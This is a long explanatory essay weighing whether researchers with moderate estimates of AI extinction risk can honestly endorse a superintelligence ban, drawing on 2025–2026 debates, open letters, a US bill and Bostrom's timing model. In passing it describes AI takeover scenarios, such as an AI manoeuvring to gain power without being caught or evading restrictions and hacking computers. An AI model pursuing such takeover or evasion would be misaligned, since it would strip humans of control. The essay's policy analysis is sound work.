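# Should AI researchers with moderate risk estimates publicly back a ban on superintelligence?

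## The 2025 dispute over backing a ban

In 2025, people who study the dangers of AI argued over whether researchers who think a catastrophe is possible but not likely should publicly back a ban on superintelligence. Superintelligence means AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, and several leading companies are trying to build it. The best-known advocates of a ban are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. They expect that building superintelligence with anything like today's methods would kill everyone on Earth.

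A researcher who puts the chance of human extinction from superintelligence at 20 percent has a strong reason to sign a public call for governments to prohibit its development. No regulator would license a reactor that had a one-in-five chance of ending the human race. But the researcher still thinks extinction is unlikely, and many readers of the letter will know the cause chiefly from people who treat extinction as all but certain. Signing could help stop reckless development, but it could also persuade the public that experts in general expect everyone to die. If years pass and that doesn't happen, the researcher may find it harder to be believed about anything else.

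The 20 percent is a P(doom), a common term in the field for one person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. People use the term for different events and time spans, so one person can honestly give two quite different figures. In *The title is reasonable* (2025), a member of LessWrong, the web forum where much of this argument took place, gave about a 60 percent chance that everyone would die if anyone built an AI able to defeat humanity, and about an 80 percent chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe.

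Both of those estimates are conditional, because they assume that somebody builds the system. People who quote different numbers may hold the same view if one gives a conditional estimate and the other an overall one. For example, a person might give 80 percent to catastrophe if superintelligence arrives by today's methods, think there is a 25 percent chance that it will arrive that way, and see no danger otherwise. That person's overall estimate is 0.8 × 0.25, or 20 percent. Here, a "moderate" estimate means roughly 10 to 30 percent, and a "near-certain message" means a public claim that building superintelligence would almost surely kill everyone.

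The last term, common knowledge, explains why anyone thought signatures would matter. People have common knowledge of a fact when they know it, know that others know it, and can act together because of that. Game theorists illustrate the lack of it with hunters who can each catch a rabbit alone but must work together to catch a stag. Every hunter may prefer the stag but still go after rabbits, since none can be sure the others will join in. Supporters see a ban on superintelligence as a similar case, in which many people may privately want a ban but none acts, for the same reason.

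### From June to October 2025

Two open letters had already tried to show AI researchers that others shared their concerns. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems stronger than GPT-4. Two months later the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. The statement proposed no policy, so someone who put the risk at 5 percent could sign it as easily as someone who put it at 95 percent.

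On 26 June 2025, Soares published an essay on his institute's site, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He urged people in the field to say what they believed, loudly and often, and called much of their communication cowardly in content rather than tone. His example was SB 1047, a California bill that, in his summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to be explicit about extinction. After the governor vetoed the bill, one of the drafters concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares thought it had been too timid. He argued that nobody who really expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports, and that politicians could tell, but he conceded that the episode fitted both explanations.

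Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. Its central claim is that if anyone builds superintelligence using anything remotely like current techniques and understanding, everyone will die. In their online supplement, they explain that they mean the title the way someone might shout at a friend who is about to drink poison, and do not claim complete certainty. They propose a worldwide halt, with governments monitoring the computing power that AI training requires.

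Several reviewers who already feared AI disagreed about the book's confidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, wrote in *Book Review* that he would add "probably" before "dies" in the title and otherwise agreed. Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, complained in *More Was Possible* that Yudkowsky and Soares never fully explain some of their premises. Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control even when their makers cannot trust them. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), he called the first two parts the best available explanation of the basic case for a general audience and recommended the book, but rejected its thesis. He objected that Yudkowsky and Soares slide between a claim with caveats and the unqualified claim in the title. Superintelligence may arrive after years of fairly powerful AI, when researchers are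 much more practised at catching its failures, and Yudkowsky and Soares say almost nothing about whether that would change the outcome.

The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, was harsher. He had called the book disappointing in a short review, and he explained why in a comment under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He feared that readers would come away with "a bad strategic picture", though he did not dispute that the risk is worryingly high.

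On 19 September, three days after the book came out, two LessWrong writers addressed safety researchers at AI companies who privately thought the race to superintelligence was unacceptable. They asked these researchers to say publicly that they would prefer a ban, and asked those with influence to press their employers to promise that nobody would suffer for speaking out. They said everyone else should honour colleagues who spoke out and doubt the motives of people who joined a company and kept quiet. They counted researchers as having spoken publicly only if their colleagues could tell whether they would prefer a ban to racing.

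Some employees replied in the comments that they supported a global ban or pause. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models) at Google DeepMind, refused to back one. He thought a ban was politically infeasible and would probably go badly in practice. He expected that publicly calling for one would either go unnoticed or reduce his influence inside the company. He argued that even if half of all safety staff spoke up, outsiders would still see a confusing mix of opinions, because many others sincerely disagreed.

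*The title is reasonable* appeared the next day. Its writer grouped complaints about the book into three types: that Yudkowsky and Soares had exaggerated, that they were wildly overconfident and would cost everyone credibility, and that the most simplistic view would now be the most visible one. He rejected the first two and had some sympathy for the third. Nanda replied there too. He read the book as defending a probability above 98 percent, which he thought unreasonable, but he considered a figure above 20 percent "highly defensible" and enough to support many of the book's conclusions.

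Then, on 22 October, the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence* (the October statement), which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that could be lifted once scientists broadly agreed the work was safe and the public accepted it. It gives no probability estimate. The institute's newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, listed among the signers the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon, the former national security adviser Susan Rice, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The count later passed 71,000. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said he had offered the statement to the chief executives of all the American frontier AI companies and that none had signed, a sharp change from 2023. Soares signed. According to Mowshowitz,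 in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Soares would have written a different statement but did not want to quarrel over small differences.

### The case for signing and the case against

Those who wanted moderates to back a ban argued that a 20 percent chance of extinction is already far too high to accept, so a researcher need not reach 90 percent before asking governments to intervene. One commenter under the 19 September post supported a ban for this reason, despite having a risk estimate that was not very high. Rob Bensinger of MIRI told Shlegeris, in an exchange reproduced under *A reply to MacAskill*, that it mattered overwhelmingly more to MIRI whether people agreed that the companies were irresponsible and that governments might need to halt the race than whether the risk was 20 to 50 percent or something worse. Supporters also thought that researchers'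 silence misleads people. Soares told Nanda that people who listen to interviews with safety researchers hear cheerful optimism and conclude that the scientists have things under control. Silence may also lead a privately worried politician to hold back, unsure whether the experts would support a move to stop.

Most of the researchers who declined shared the worry. MacAskill said the option to slow AI development would be extremely valuable, and bluntly called the present situation crazy. These researchers objected to endorsing a claim they thought false or at least unproven. Nanda expected thoughtful readers to find the near-certain message easy to attack and be put off by it, when a weaker, more defensible claim would have supported much of the same action. MacAskill warned that people persuaded by the book might neglect easier measures, accept a dangerous centralisation of AI development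 for the sake of safety, or give up because they think a ban lasting decades will never come. Some company researchers added that calling for a pause too early could use up political will needed for a better-timed one later. MacAskill still described himself as fairly agnostic on whether Yudkowsky and Soares were doing good on balance, and nobody in the dispute had much more than anecdotal evidence on that question.

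### Policy, honesty and effect

These positions involve three separate questions: whether a ban is good policy, whether someone with a moderate risk estimate can honestly endorse one, and whether the endorsement would work.

An Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable replied to the 19 September post. This person was about 70 percent confident that a global moratorium of a few decades would be much better than carrying on as now, provided it also covered hardware and algorithms, but was not campaigning for one in 2025. They preferred to prepare for a push after some alarming incident had changed the public mood. Someone who disagrees with the book can also support it without repeating its claims. Shlegeris thought its thesis was wrong but wanted more people to read it, because he knew of nothing half as good for laypeople.

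*The title is reasonable* answered the charge of exaggeration by pointing out, correctly, that Yudkowsky and Soares have believed their thesis for years and said so consistently. That clears the two of them, but it leaves open whether a researcher who puts the risk at 20 percent could publicly join them without misleading anyone. The answer depends on what the document commits its signers to and what the public takes a signature to mean. Soares's charge of cowardice applies to people who share his belief and hide it, but not to those who disagree with him. Nanda made this objection when he asked critics to remember that disagreement is also a plausible explanation.

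Responses to the October statement showed the same confusion. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, objected that any real version of the ban would require a powerful global authority that few signers would be happy to endorse. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a vague declaration of intent is useful because it shows people that others care, and that detailed plans can come later. Alexander also questioned Ball's picture of enforcement, but he was mostly defending what a signature achieves, while Ball was mostly asking whether the ban was good policy.

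Researchers faced the choice again in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar brought *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* to the US Congress and staff at AI companies endorsed it. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill was unlikely to pass and quoted two of those employees. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI said that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

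## What a ban demand commits a signer to

A public call for a ban can contain a claim about risk, a demand that governments act, and conditions for ending the ban. Someone who signs a claim about risk tells the public that they believe it, so they can end up contradicting their own estimate. Signing a demand tells the public what the signer wants governments to do, and people with very different risk estimates can want the same ban. The conditions set how long the signer is asking governments to keep the ban in place, so someone who wants a ban might still refuse to sign because of them.

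A reader can sort a text's statements into predictions and requests, then check whether the text says when the requests expire. If it doesn't, the signer has taken no position on that. Some texts, such as the 2023 extinction statement, make no policy demand.

Two LessWrong writers who circulated a pro-ban statement among safety researchers in 2025 used a similar test. They advised people to sign an imperfect sentence if they thought nothing in it was false, and to publish their caveats separately. They allowed some looseness, noting that "the sky is blue" is not strictly true but is true enough.

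### The four texts

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has one condition, that somebody builds superintelligence. The book's longer thesis adds two more, that the builders are "using anything remotely like current techniques" and that their work is "based on anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". Both versions are predictions, and the demand is a separate claim. *The title is reasonable*, by the LessWrong member Raemon, calls the demand, "And therefore, Shut It Down", the book's secondary thesis and points out that a reader can dispute it and still accept the prediction.

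The October statement from the Future of Life Institute consists almost entirely of a demand for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay in place at least until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the results controllable, and until there is "strong public buy-in". A context paragraph above the statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced, defines superintelligence and lists concerns from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to possible human extinction. Signers don't have to say how likely any of these outcomes is, which helps explain the range of people who signed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, they were the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, and included five Nobel laureates and several religious leaders.

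Lucius Bushnaq, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a comment under the 19 September LessWrong post that he supports "some form of global ban or pause on AGI/ASI development". AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, and ASI is superintelligence. He also thinks that if the current way of developing AI continues, "we will probably create an unaligned superintelligence that kills everyone". An unaligned superintelligence is one whose goals conflict with human interests. A person could support a ban or pause without accepting this prediction.

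Bushnaq's demand is much broader because it includes AGI. An OpenAI employee who works on making models more capable replied under the same post that the chance of superintelligence killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades was tiny. The employee would still happily support banning dangerous superintelligence in advance, but opposed any ban or pause on AI or AGI, partly because it would deprive people of the benefits. They could have agreed to a demand about superintelligence alone, despite a risk estimate far below 20 percent, but not to Bushnaq's.

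The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is much more detailed, but its sponsors have described its target inconsistently. In their summary of 3 September 2026, Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence as AI whose capabilities "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A press release from Sanders' office the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described systems that "surpass human intelligence". When they unveiled the bill on 23 September, Cappelletti reported the definition as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could destroy or disempower humanity. The difference matters because AI that only matches people across a broad range of tasks is close to what many researchers call AGI.

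The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. A separate pause on the most advanced AI would last until a new federal department had set safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The sponsors also want the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

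Del Schlangen's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (Reason, 2026) points out that the bill would also prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "precursor" traits, defined as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. These include the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models can do both. Schlangen concluded that the bill would outlaw systems already in use, and added that its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Schlangen is a critic, and a court might read "automate" more narrowly. But an endorser can't dismiss this reading as a critic's invention, because it uses the sponsors' own description of current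 AI.

| Text | Claim about risk | Demand | End of the ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The book's title | Everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence | None | Not applicable |
| The book's longer thesis | Everyone dies if anyone builds it with techniques and understanding like today's | None in the thesis; the book separately proposes a worldwide halt | Not in the thesis |
| October statement | None in the statement; the context paragraph mentions possible extinction | Prohibit development of superintelligence | Not before broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in |
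| Bushnaq's comment | If development continues as now, superintelligence will probably kill everyone | Some form of global ban or pause on AGI and superintelligence | Unspecified |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No probability in the sponsors' summary; Sanders calls AI an existential threat | Ban superintelligence and systems with precursor traits; pause advanced AI | Never for superintelligence; the pause ends when a regulator has set rules |

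### The book's two claims

Shlegeris complained that the book switches between its longer thesis and the unqualified claim in its title, but he was quite sympathetic to the version with caveats. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* he set out two possible arguments from that version to the conclusion that everyone will die. Both start from the premise that if anyone built superintelligence with current techniques, in a world like today's, everyone would die.

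One argument also includes the claim that superintelligence will actually arrive in a world very similar to today's. That could be true if it came very soon, or if weaker AI had little effect on the world beforehand. Shlegeris made this argument about five years earlier, before he began to change his mind about how abruptly AI would advance. He used to think that Yudkowsky and Soares were making it too, but he now thinks they are not, because they take no firm position on timing and don't want to claim that weaker AI will be unimportant.

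In the other argument, superintelligence might be decades away and the world may have changed a great deal by then, but none of this affects the outcome. That last premise is doubtful. Shlegeris attributes it to Yudkowsky and Soares and rejects it. He expects the years before superintelligence to offer many opportunities to reduce the risk, and thinks most of the effort should go into using them. This is his core disagreement with them, both about how likely an AI takeover is and about what to do.

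Some commenters thought Shlegeris had undersold the book. One pointed to its eleventh chapter, where Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI safety research to alchemy. The commenter read this as an argument that the field can't mature in time, and said Shlegeris was hoping it would go from alchemy to a successful first moon landing in about three years. This argument bears directly on the doubtful premise, but a comparison can't show how much researchers will learn when they have much stronger AI to study and to help them.

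Another commenter replied that the book argues clearly for the conditional claim only, and that this claim is straightforwardly true. Shlegeris had already told someone else that "we might be okay" is an objection to the claim that AI is almost guaranteed to cause a catastrophe, but not to the claim that it might cause one.

He had doubts about the conditional version too. He thought its arguments were much stronger for AI vastly more intelligent than people than for AI that is barely superintelligent. He also thought it unclear whether a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone while taking over. A researcher could therefore expect humanity to lose control and still think "everyone dies" is false.

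### Whether the title is reasonable

Raemon defended the book's title by defining its terms. He took "it" to mean an AI smart enough to defeat humanity with confidence, including one that is only somewhat powerful but can manoeuvre its way to more power without getting caught. He took "current techniques" to mean growing an AI through opaque training, so that its makers can't guess with reasonable confidence how powerful the next version will be or how it will behave in unusual cases. He admitted that the book is slightly unclear about this.

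Many apparent objections therefore don't contradict the thesis. Someone who expects interpretability research to make AI predictable is imagining a world in which the condition about present understanding no longer holds. Someone who expects a careful company to stop in time is imagining that nobody builds superintelligence. Raemon also compared the title to that of an imaginary 1950s book, *Nuclear War would kill us all*. He thought such a book would have been wrong, but he would not have called its authors unreasonable for arguing it, especially if they discussed the chance that some people would survive.

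Shlegeris's charge of equivocation amounts to calling this a motte-and-bailey, in which a speaker makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and returns to the bold one once the challenger has gone. Here the bold claim is that superintelligence kills everyone, and the modest one is that it does so if people build it with as little understanding as they have now. Raemon can answer that Yudkowsky and Soares state the modest claim in the book, but a person who endorses only the title endorses the claim without its caveats.

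Raemon's reading also weakens the step from prediction to demand. If the thesis covers only AI built with present understanding, it implies nothing about AI built after understanding improves, and a person who expects rapid improvement may see no need to stop everything now. Raemon accepts this and describes that person as disagreeing with the secondary thesis. The narrow claim does imply that nobody should build superintelligence until understanding has improved. This is close to the October statement's demand, whose first condition for lifting the ban serves the same purpose as the book's caveat.

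### Objections to the October statement's wording

An OpenAI employee explained on LessWrong why they would not sign the statement, though they encouraged any colleague who wanted to. They called it vague and hard to put into practice because people have no agreed definition of superintelligence, let alone of what counts as developing it rather than AI in general. The statement's context paragraph does define superintelligence, but it doesn't specify where ordinary AI development ends. That is the harder problem, because companies reach stronger systems by improving the ones they have.

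Mowshowitz interpreted the statement as forbidding any action with a substantial chance of being the immediate cause of superintelligence, under anything like present conditions. He added that its loudest critics did not expect superintelligence within a few years, so by their own forecasts a reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI development in the meantime. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the same statement a "Stop AI" letter.

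Tegmark answered that lawyers should settle such questions after the political will exists. He argued that people rightly called for a ban on child labour without first defining "child" or "labour". On LessWrong he made the same point about laws against child pornography, whose details experts and legislators worked out only after broad agreement that some ban was necessary. Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. Ball has a point, since a child's age is a matter of record and nobody has a comparable test for superintelligence.

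Still, Tegmark is right about what a signature means. A signer commits to an aim and is free to oppose a bad law that pursues it. The drawback is that other people draft the laws. The *AI Data Center Moratorium*, a March 2026 bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders to halt construction of new AI data centres, quotes the October statement in its findings and names Hinton and Bengio among those behind it. Neither man had endorsed a halt to data centres by signing the statement.

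One commenter, who had signed the 2023 statement, said they would happily have signed this one without the public buy-in clause. They distrusted direct democracy after decades of living in California, cited Brexit, and argued that free speech, immigration and free markets exist because elites defended them against popular instinct. They agreed that the statement doesn't require a referendum but thought a vote or poll was the most likely way to test for buy-in. A commenter on Mowshowitz's blog asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions.

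Supporters could point to polling, quoted by a commenter on the Future of Life Institute's statement, in which 64 percent of people thought developers should either wait until superhuman AI is proven safe and controllable or never build it, while 5 percent supported the status quo. This is evidence of support for the ban, but it doesn't show how the public would decide when to lift it. The clause also commits a signer to more than safety. Signers would be asking governments to keep the ban if voters remain unpersuaded, even after scientists agree that the danger has passed, so someone who thinks scientific agreement should be enough to lift the ban disagrees with the text.

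The OpenAI employee also feared that a prohibition would push companies or nations to develop AI in secret, when transparency is essential for safety. Another commenter, answering Ball, noted that restraint need not involve central control or binding international law, and cited the 1975 Asilomar moratorium, in which biologists voluntarily paused some genetic engineering experiments. The biologists had far less money at stake than AI companies do, so the example does little to answer the worry about secrecy. Because that worry is about a ban's effects, a researcher who shares it has a reason to refuse the demand whatever their risk estimate.

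Ball surprised the statement's supporters by telling them he would have stayed silent if it had read simply "we shouldn't do this ever". He was troubled by the idea of banning something until it is proven safe, because he couldn't see how existing research would proceed in the meantime. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, had assumed that the clause about proving safety was a concession to people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubted that Ball would have kept quiet.

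The statement asks for scientific consensus, and "proven safe" is Ball's phrase. Mowshowitz thought that nobody could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and that people would instead reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as they do with most things. Ball still identified a real difficulty, because scientists would have to agree about a system that nobody is allowed to build, and the statement doesn't specify which experiments they could run to reach agreement.

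The last objection is that a ban would be permanent, which researchers also raised against the statement that the two LessWrong writers were circulating. The writers replied that politicians can overturn any ban, and that they wanted one about as hard to reverse as the bans on human cloning or ozone-depleting chemicals. They said any ban can already end if scientists and the public change their minds. One commenter preferred to add an explicit condition or call it a pause, and thought Bushnaq's "ban or pause" solved the problem because it allows for an indefinite pause or a temporary ban.

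The October statement calls for a prohibition "not lifted before" there is consensus and buy-in, but it doesn't oblige anyone to lift the prohibition once both exist. People who want superintelligence banned forever can therefore sign alongside people who want it built in twenty years.

### What someone at 20 percent can sign

The answer depends on what the 20 percent assumes. If it means a 20 percent chance of extinction if somebody builds superintelligence with today's methods, then this researcher disbelieves both the book's title and its longer thesis. They also disbelieve Bushnaq's prediction, since "probably" means more than half.

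If the 20 percent is an overall estimate, the conditional estimate could be much higher. Let *c* be the chance of catastrophe if somebody builds superintelligence under the conditions a text describes, and *q* the chance that somebody does so. The overall estimate must be at least *c* × *q*, so *q* can be at most 0.2 ÷ *c*.

To be 95 percent confident in the book's longer thesis, the researcher must put the chance of anyone building superintelligence in that way at about 21 percent or less. To be equally confident in the title, they must apply the same limit to the chance of anyone building it by any method within the period their estimate covers. Bushnaq's prediction is easier to accept, since a researcher who puts *c* at 55 percent can accept it if *q* is no more than about 36 percent.

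A researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 20 percent and expects somebody to build superintelligence can't sign the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as a statement of their own belief. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Shlegeris offered a weaker claim that he would back. It says that it is unclear whether humanity will survive, that AI developers should have to show an extremely low probability of extinction, and that they are not on track to do so. This claim is consistent with a 20 percent estimate.

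A researcher who signs the October statement has to want the prohibition and accept both conditions for lifting it, including public buy-in, but does not assert any probability. If they want the ban or pause to cover AGI, they can also sign Bushnaq's sentence of support without asserting a probability, and leave out his prediction if they don't share it.

Moderate risk estimates don't rule out supporting the Act either. Cerón Uribe of OpenAI endorsed it without treating disaster as certain. But Sanders and Casar define the banned systems by their capabilities, so the permanent ban would cover even a superintelligence that people had learned to control. A researcher who wants a ban only until the science is good enough would be endorsing one that would not end at that point, along with criminal penalties that, on Schlangen's reading, could apply to people working on models that companies already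 run.

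## Whether a 10 to 30 percent estimate supports a ban

Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 20 percent can honestly sign a demand for a ban if they want one, but they need several other numbers to decide whether they do.

Researchers with a 10 to 30 percent estimate need to know how far a ban would reduce the risk. From the benefit of that reduction, they should subtract the harm of delay, because a ban postpones whatever good superintelligence would do, and people will die in the meantime of diseases it could have cured. They should also subtract the expected harm of a badly made ban, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its likelihood. Even if the ban's net benefit is positive, it has to exceed that of the best alternative government policy on AI. A researcher deciding whether to speak up should then multiply each option's net benefit by the chance that speaking up changes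 the outcome.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and measures losses in points. One point is a loss as bad as a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of extinction.

Suppose the risk is 20 percent and a ban would cut it to 8, a reduction of 12 points. If the harm from delay is equivalent to 4 points of risk and the expected harm from a badly made ban to 5, the ban's net benefit is 3 points. A package of smaller measures, such as safety research and outside testing of AI models, would cut the risk only to 12 percent, but its downsides would be equivalent to just 1 point, so its net benefit is 7. The researcher should prefer the package, although the ban would leave less risk from AI.

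If the researcher thinks the package of smaller measures would only bring the risk down to 17 percent, its net benefit falls to 2 and the ban becomes the better option, even though their original risk estimate hasn't changed.

Someone who puts the risk at 95 percent might think a ban would cut it to 60 percent and the package only to 90. After subtracting downsides of 9 points for the ban and 1 for the package, the ban has a net benefit of 26 points and the package 4. The ban's downsides would have to exceed 31 points before the package came out ahead, so this person could badly underestimate them and still be right to want a ban. A person at 20 percent has much less room for error.

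The table adds the two ends of the moderate range, 10 and 30 percent. It uses the same assumption as the first case, that a ban removes 60 percent of the risk and the package removes 40 percent.

| Starting risk | Risk after ban | Ban's net benefit | Risk after package | Package's net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 4 | −3 | 6 | 3 |
| 20 | 8 | 3 | 12 | 7 |
| 20, with a weak package | 8 | 3 | 17 | 2 |
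| 30 | 12 | 9 | 18 | 11 |
| 95 | 60 | 26 | 90 | 4 |

On these numbers, a researcher who puts the risk at 10 percent should think a ban is worse than doing nothing. One who puts it at 30 percent should think a ban is much better than doing nothing, though still slightly worse than the package.

One person's public support changes the odds of either policy very little. If it raises both by the same amount, then in the first 20 percent case the package is the better one to support, by 7 to 3. But if it raises the ban's odds three times as much as the package's, perhaps because few researchers have yet asked for a ban, the ban is the better one to support even though the package is the better policy. If Neel Nanda is right that a ban is politically infeasible, support would raise the ban's odds far less than the package's, which favors supporting the package.

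A researcher may not have to choose between the ban and the package. If governments could do both, the combined downsides would total 10 points. Reducing the risk from 20 to 5 percent would then give a net benefit of 5 points, which is better than the ban alone but worse than the package alone. Doing both would be the best option if it reduced the risk to below 3 percent. Supporting both in public is easier than enacting both, provided that support for one doesn't damage the other's chances.

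### Moderate odds as a reason to stop

The usual argument for a ban based on moderate risk estimates leaves out most of this comparison. The argument is that no other industry may impose a one-in-five chance of death on its customers, let alone on everyone else, so AI companies shouldn't be allowed to either.

Commenters debated this comparison under Soares's MIRI essay on courage. One said that many people in the field find the situation "unacceptable by any normal standards of risk management" but end up telling outsiders that stopping is naive. Another, writing from what they called the 25 percent perspective, admitted to having made that mistake but disliked the appeal to normal standards, saying there are none for the future of humanity. They found the appeal as silly as the United States or Britain citing such standards when debating whether to join the Second World War.

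This reply has some force. A regulator who refuses to license a dangerous reactor can get electricity elsewhere, and needn't worry that somebody will build the reactor in secret as a result. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence can't assume that its benefits are available elsewhere or that nobody will build it in secret. But the comparison with other industries still supports the view that a company should have to show that a risk is very small before exposing everyone to it. Shlegeris holds that view without accepting the book's thesis. Either a ban or a licensing system could enforce this requirement.

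Rob Bensinger of MIRI similarly argued that even an optimist should see a double-digit chance that racing to superintelligence ends in ruin, because nobody should be more than 90 percent confident in the whole chain of assumptions that a good outcome depends on. MacAskill replied that the book did not argue for a 10 percent chance of ruin. That is true, but it does not refute Bensinger's argument, which gives moderates a good reason to be alarmed.

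An X user who posts as Harlan made the same complaint as a joke. In it, people at one extreme think superintelligence is very likely to cause our extinction and want to delay it, while people at the other see no chance of this and don't want a delay. The "nuanced, moderate take" is that extinction is moderately likely, and "Don't try to delay it." The joke fairly criticizes anyone who offers a moderate estimate as a reason for no delay at all. It doesn't apply to people who want to slow AI down but expect a ban to have too many downsides or go wrong, including several of the best-known moderates.

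### What a delay would cost

Zach Robinson runs the Centre for Effective Altruism and sits on the trust that elects directors to Anthropic's board. When the book came out, Robinson thanked Yudkowsky and Soares for drawing attention to AI safety but said they were wrong to treat doom as inevitable. Robinson argued that people who are certain AI will kill everyone give no weight to its potential benefits. Technology had doubled life expectancy and sharply reduced extreme poverty over two centuries, Robinson said, and AI could speed up this progress. Robinson also warned that focusing on extinction draws attention away from other dangers, such as authoritarian power grabs, and said that stopping all AI development and accelerating it are not the only options.

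Critics pointed out that the book says doom is avoidable if nobody builds superintelligence. One of them was also quite uncertain whether superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone, but still thought Robinson's conclusions were wild. This critic saw the choice as one between ending scarcity now at a high risk of extinction and ending it later at a much lower risk, with a pause also giving governments more time to deal with the other dangers on Robinson's list. Robinson had also conceded that most people wouldn't accept even a 0.3 percent chance of their loved ones dying, which weakens his argument against alarm.

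The critic is right that humanity as a whole would only get the benefits later, but someone who dies of cancer in the third year of a ban would never get them. About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 62 million a year. If superintelligence could have saved many of them, those people would die because of the delay.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to quantify this loss. Bostrom, a philosopher who had spent two decades warning about human extinction, rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, because everyone now alive will die anyway. He counts only the interests of people who already exist, an approach philosophers call person-affecting, and leaves future generations for later work.

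His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch goes well, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, so it does for any risk below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent, still above the 10 to 30 percent range.

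This model applies to a permanent ban, such as the one in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The prohibition proposed in the October statement could end, so the relevant question there is how long to wait.

### Bostrom's timing model

To answer that question, Bostrom assumes that each person has a constant 1-in-40 yearly chance of dying before superintelligence (*m₀*), and a 1-in-1,400 chance after a successful launch (*m₁*). The risk that a launch kills everyone starts at *p₀*, and safety research shrinks it by the same proportion every year, at a continuous rate *r*. If the launch happens after *t* years, a person's expected remaining life is:

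E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first part counts the years a person can expect to live while waiting. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. The best launch time is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best not to wait. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include a starting risk of 20 percent, and the formula gives the figures for 10 and 30 percent.

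| Yearly fall in risk from safety research | Best delay at 10 percent risk | At 20 percent | At 30 percent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 percent | None | None | None |
| 10 percent | None | 8.1 months | 4.5 years |
| 50 percent | 1.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.1 years |

When safety research is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur during the delay. When it is very fast, a short wait removes most of the risk. In the model's middle row, the best policy is to launch once the risk of killing everyone has fallen to about 19 percent, however high it started.

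The formula also gives the risk reduction needed to justify each year of delay. At 20 percent risk, a year of waiting must cut the risk by about 1.9 points, so the 4 points that the worked example assigns to delay correspond to about two years. At 95 percent, a cut of about 0.05 points a year is enough, because people who are almost sure to die at the launch lose very little by postponing it. The worked example kept the ban's drawbacks at 9 points in both cases, so it probably understated how strongly a near-certain estimate favours a ban. For a moderate at 20 percent, the formula implies that waiting longer than about nine years is worse than launching now, even if the wait removes the risk completely.

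Bostrom then changes the assumptions one after another. If people discount future years at 3 percent a year, the best delay in the 20 percent case with 10 percent yearly progress rises from 8.1 months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best choice is to launch immediately. If people are also cautious about gambling with the years they already expect to have, the best delay rises to 1.1 years.

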